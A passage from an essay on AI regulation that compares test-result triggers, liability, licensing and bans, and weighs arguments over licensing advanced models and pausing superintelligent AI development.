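| Triggers tied to test results | Which result should require action | Mostly the cost of testing | The test or threshold may be badly chosen |
| Liability | Who should pay for which harms | Insurance, and useful products that companies abandon | Victims may be unable to prove the cause |
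| Licensing | Which systems are too risky to allow without permission | Delay and less competition | People outside the system can ignore it |
| Bans | That the harm outweighs the benefits | All the benefits of the banned use | Hard to enforce on private computers |

Triggers are useful when people disagree about the probability of a danger. For example, a law could require stronger safeguards if a trial found that beginners with AI were far better at making viruses than beginners without it. Someone who thinks this result is unlikely should expect the law to require little beyond the trials, and someone who fears it would get protection. Companies should not be able to choose the tests for their own models. Safeguards can take months to develop, so the law has to trigger them well before the danger arrives.

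Under liability, companies decide for themselves how to avoid being sued, so regulators don't have to specify safeguards. Liability works poorly when the cause is in dispute, as in the chatbot suicide cases, or when the damage is more than a company could pay. It can also discourage useful products. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

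Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing for advanced AI because criminals would ignore it and the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also warn that if everyone relied on a few licensed models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that restrictions would delay wide access to dangerous abilities by at most a few months.

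A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix weaknesses, as they did with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The case against licensing is also weaker for loss of control than for crime. A thief can download an open model, but only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and a licensing authority would need to watch those organisations.

Bans need less evidence when the banned product has little value, as with nudification apps. A ban on superintelligent AI, like the one Bernie Sanders proposed, is much harder to judge because the possible benefits are enormous and the damage might be irreversible. Its supporters have to show that the danger is likely enough and that developers in other countries would stop too, since otherwise the ban might prevent very little of the damage. An international pause with a fixed end date and an agreed list of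 tests to run in the meantime would be easier to justify. Like the temporary rule for the banks, it would allow time to learn without committing anyone to a permanent ban.
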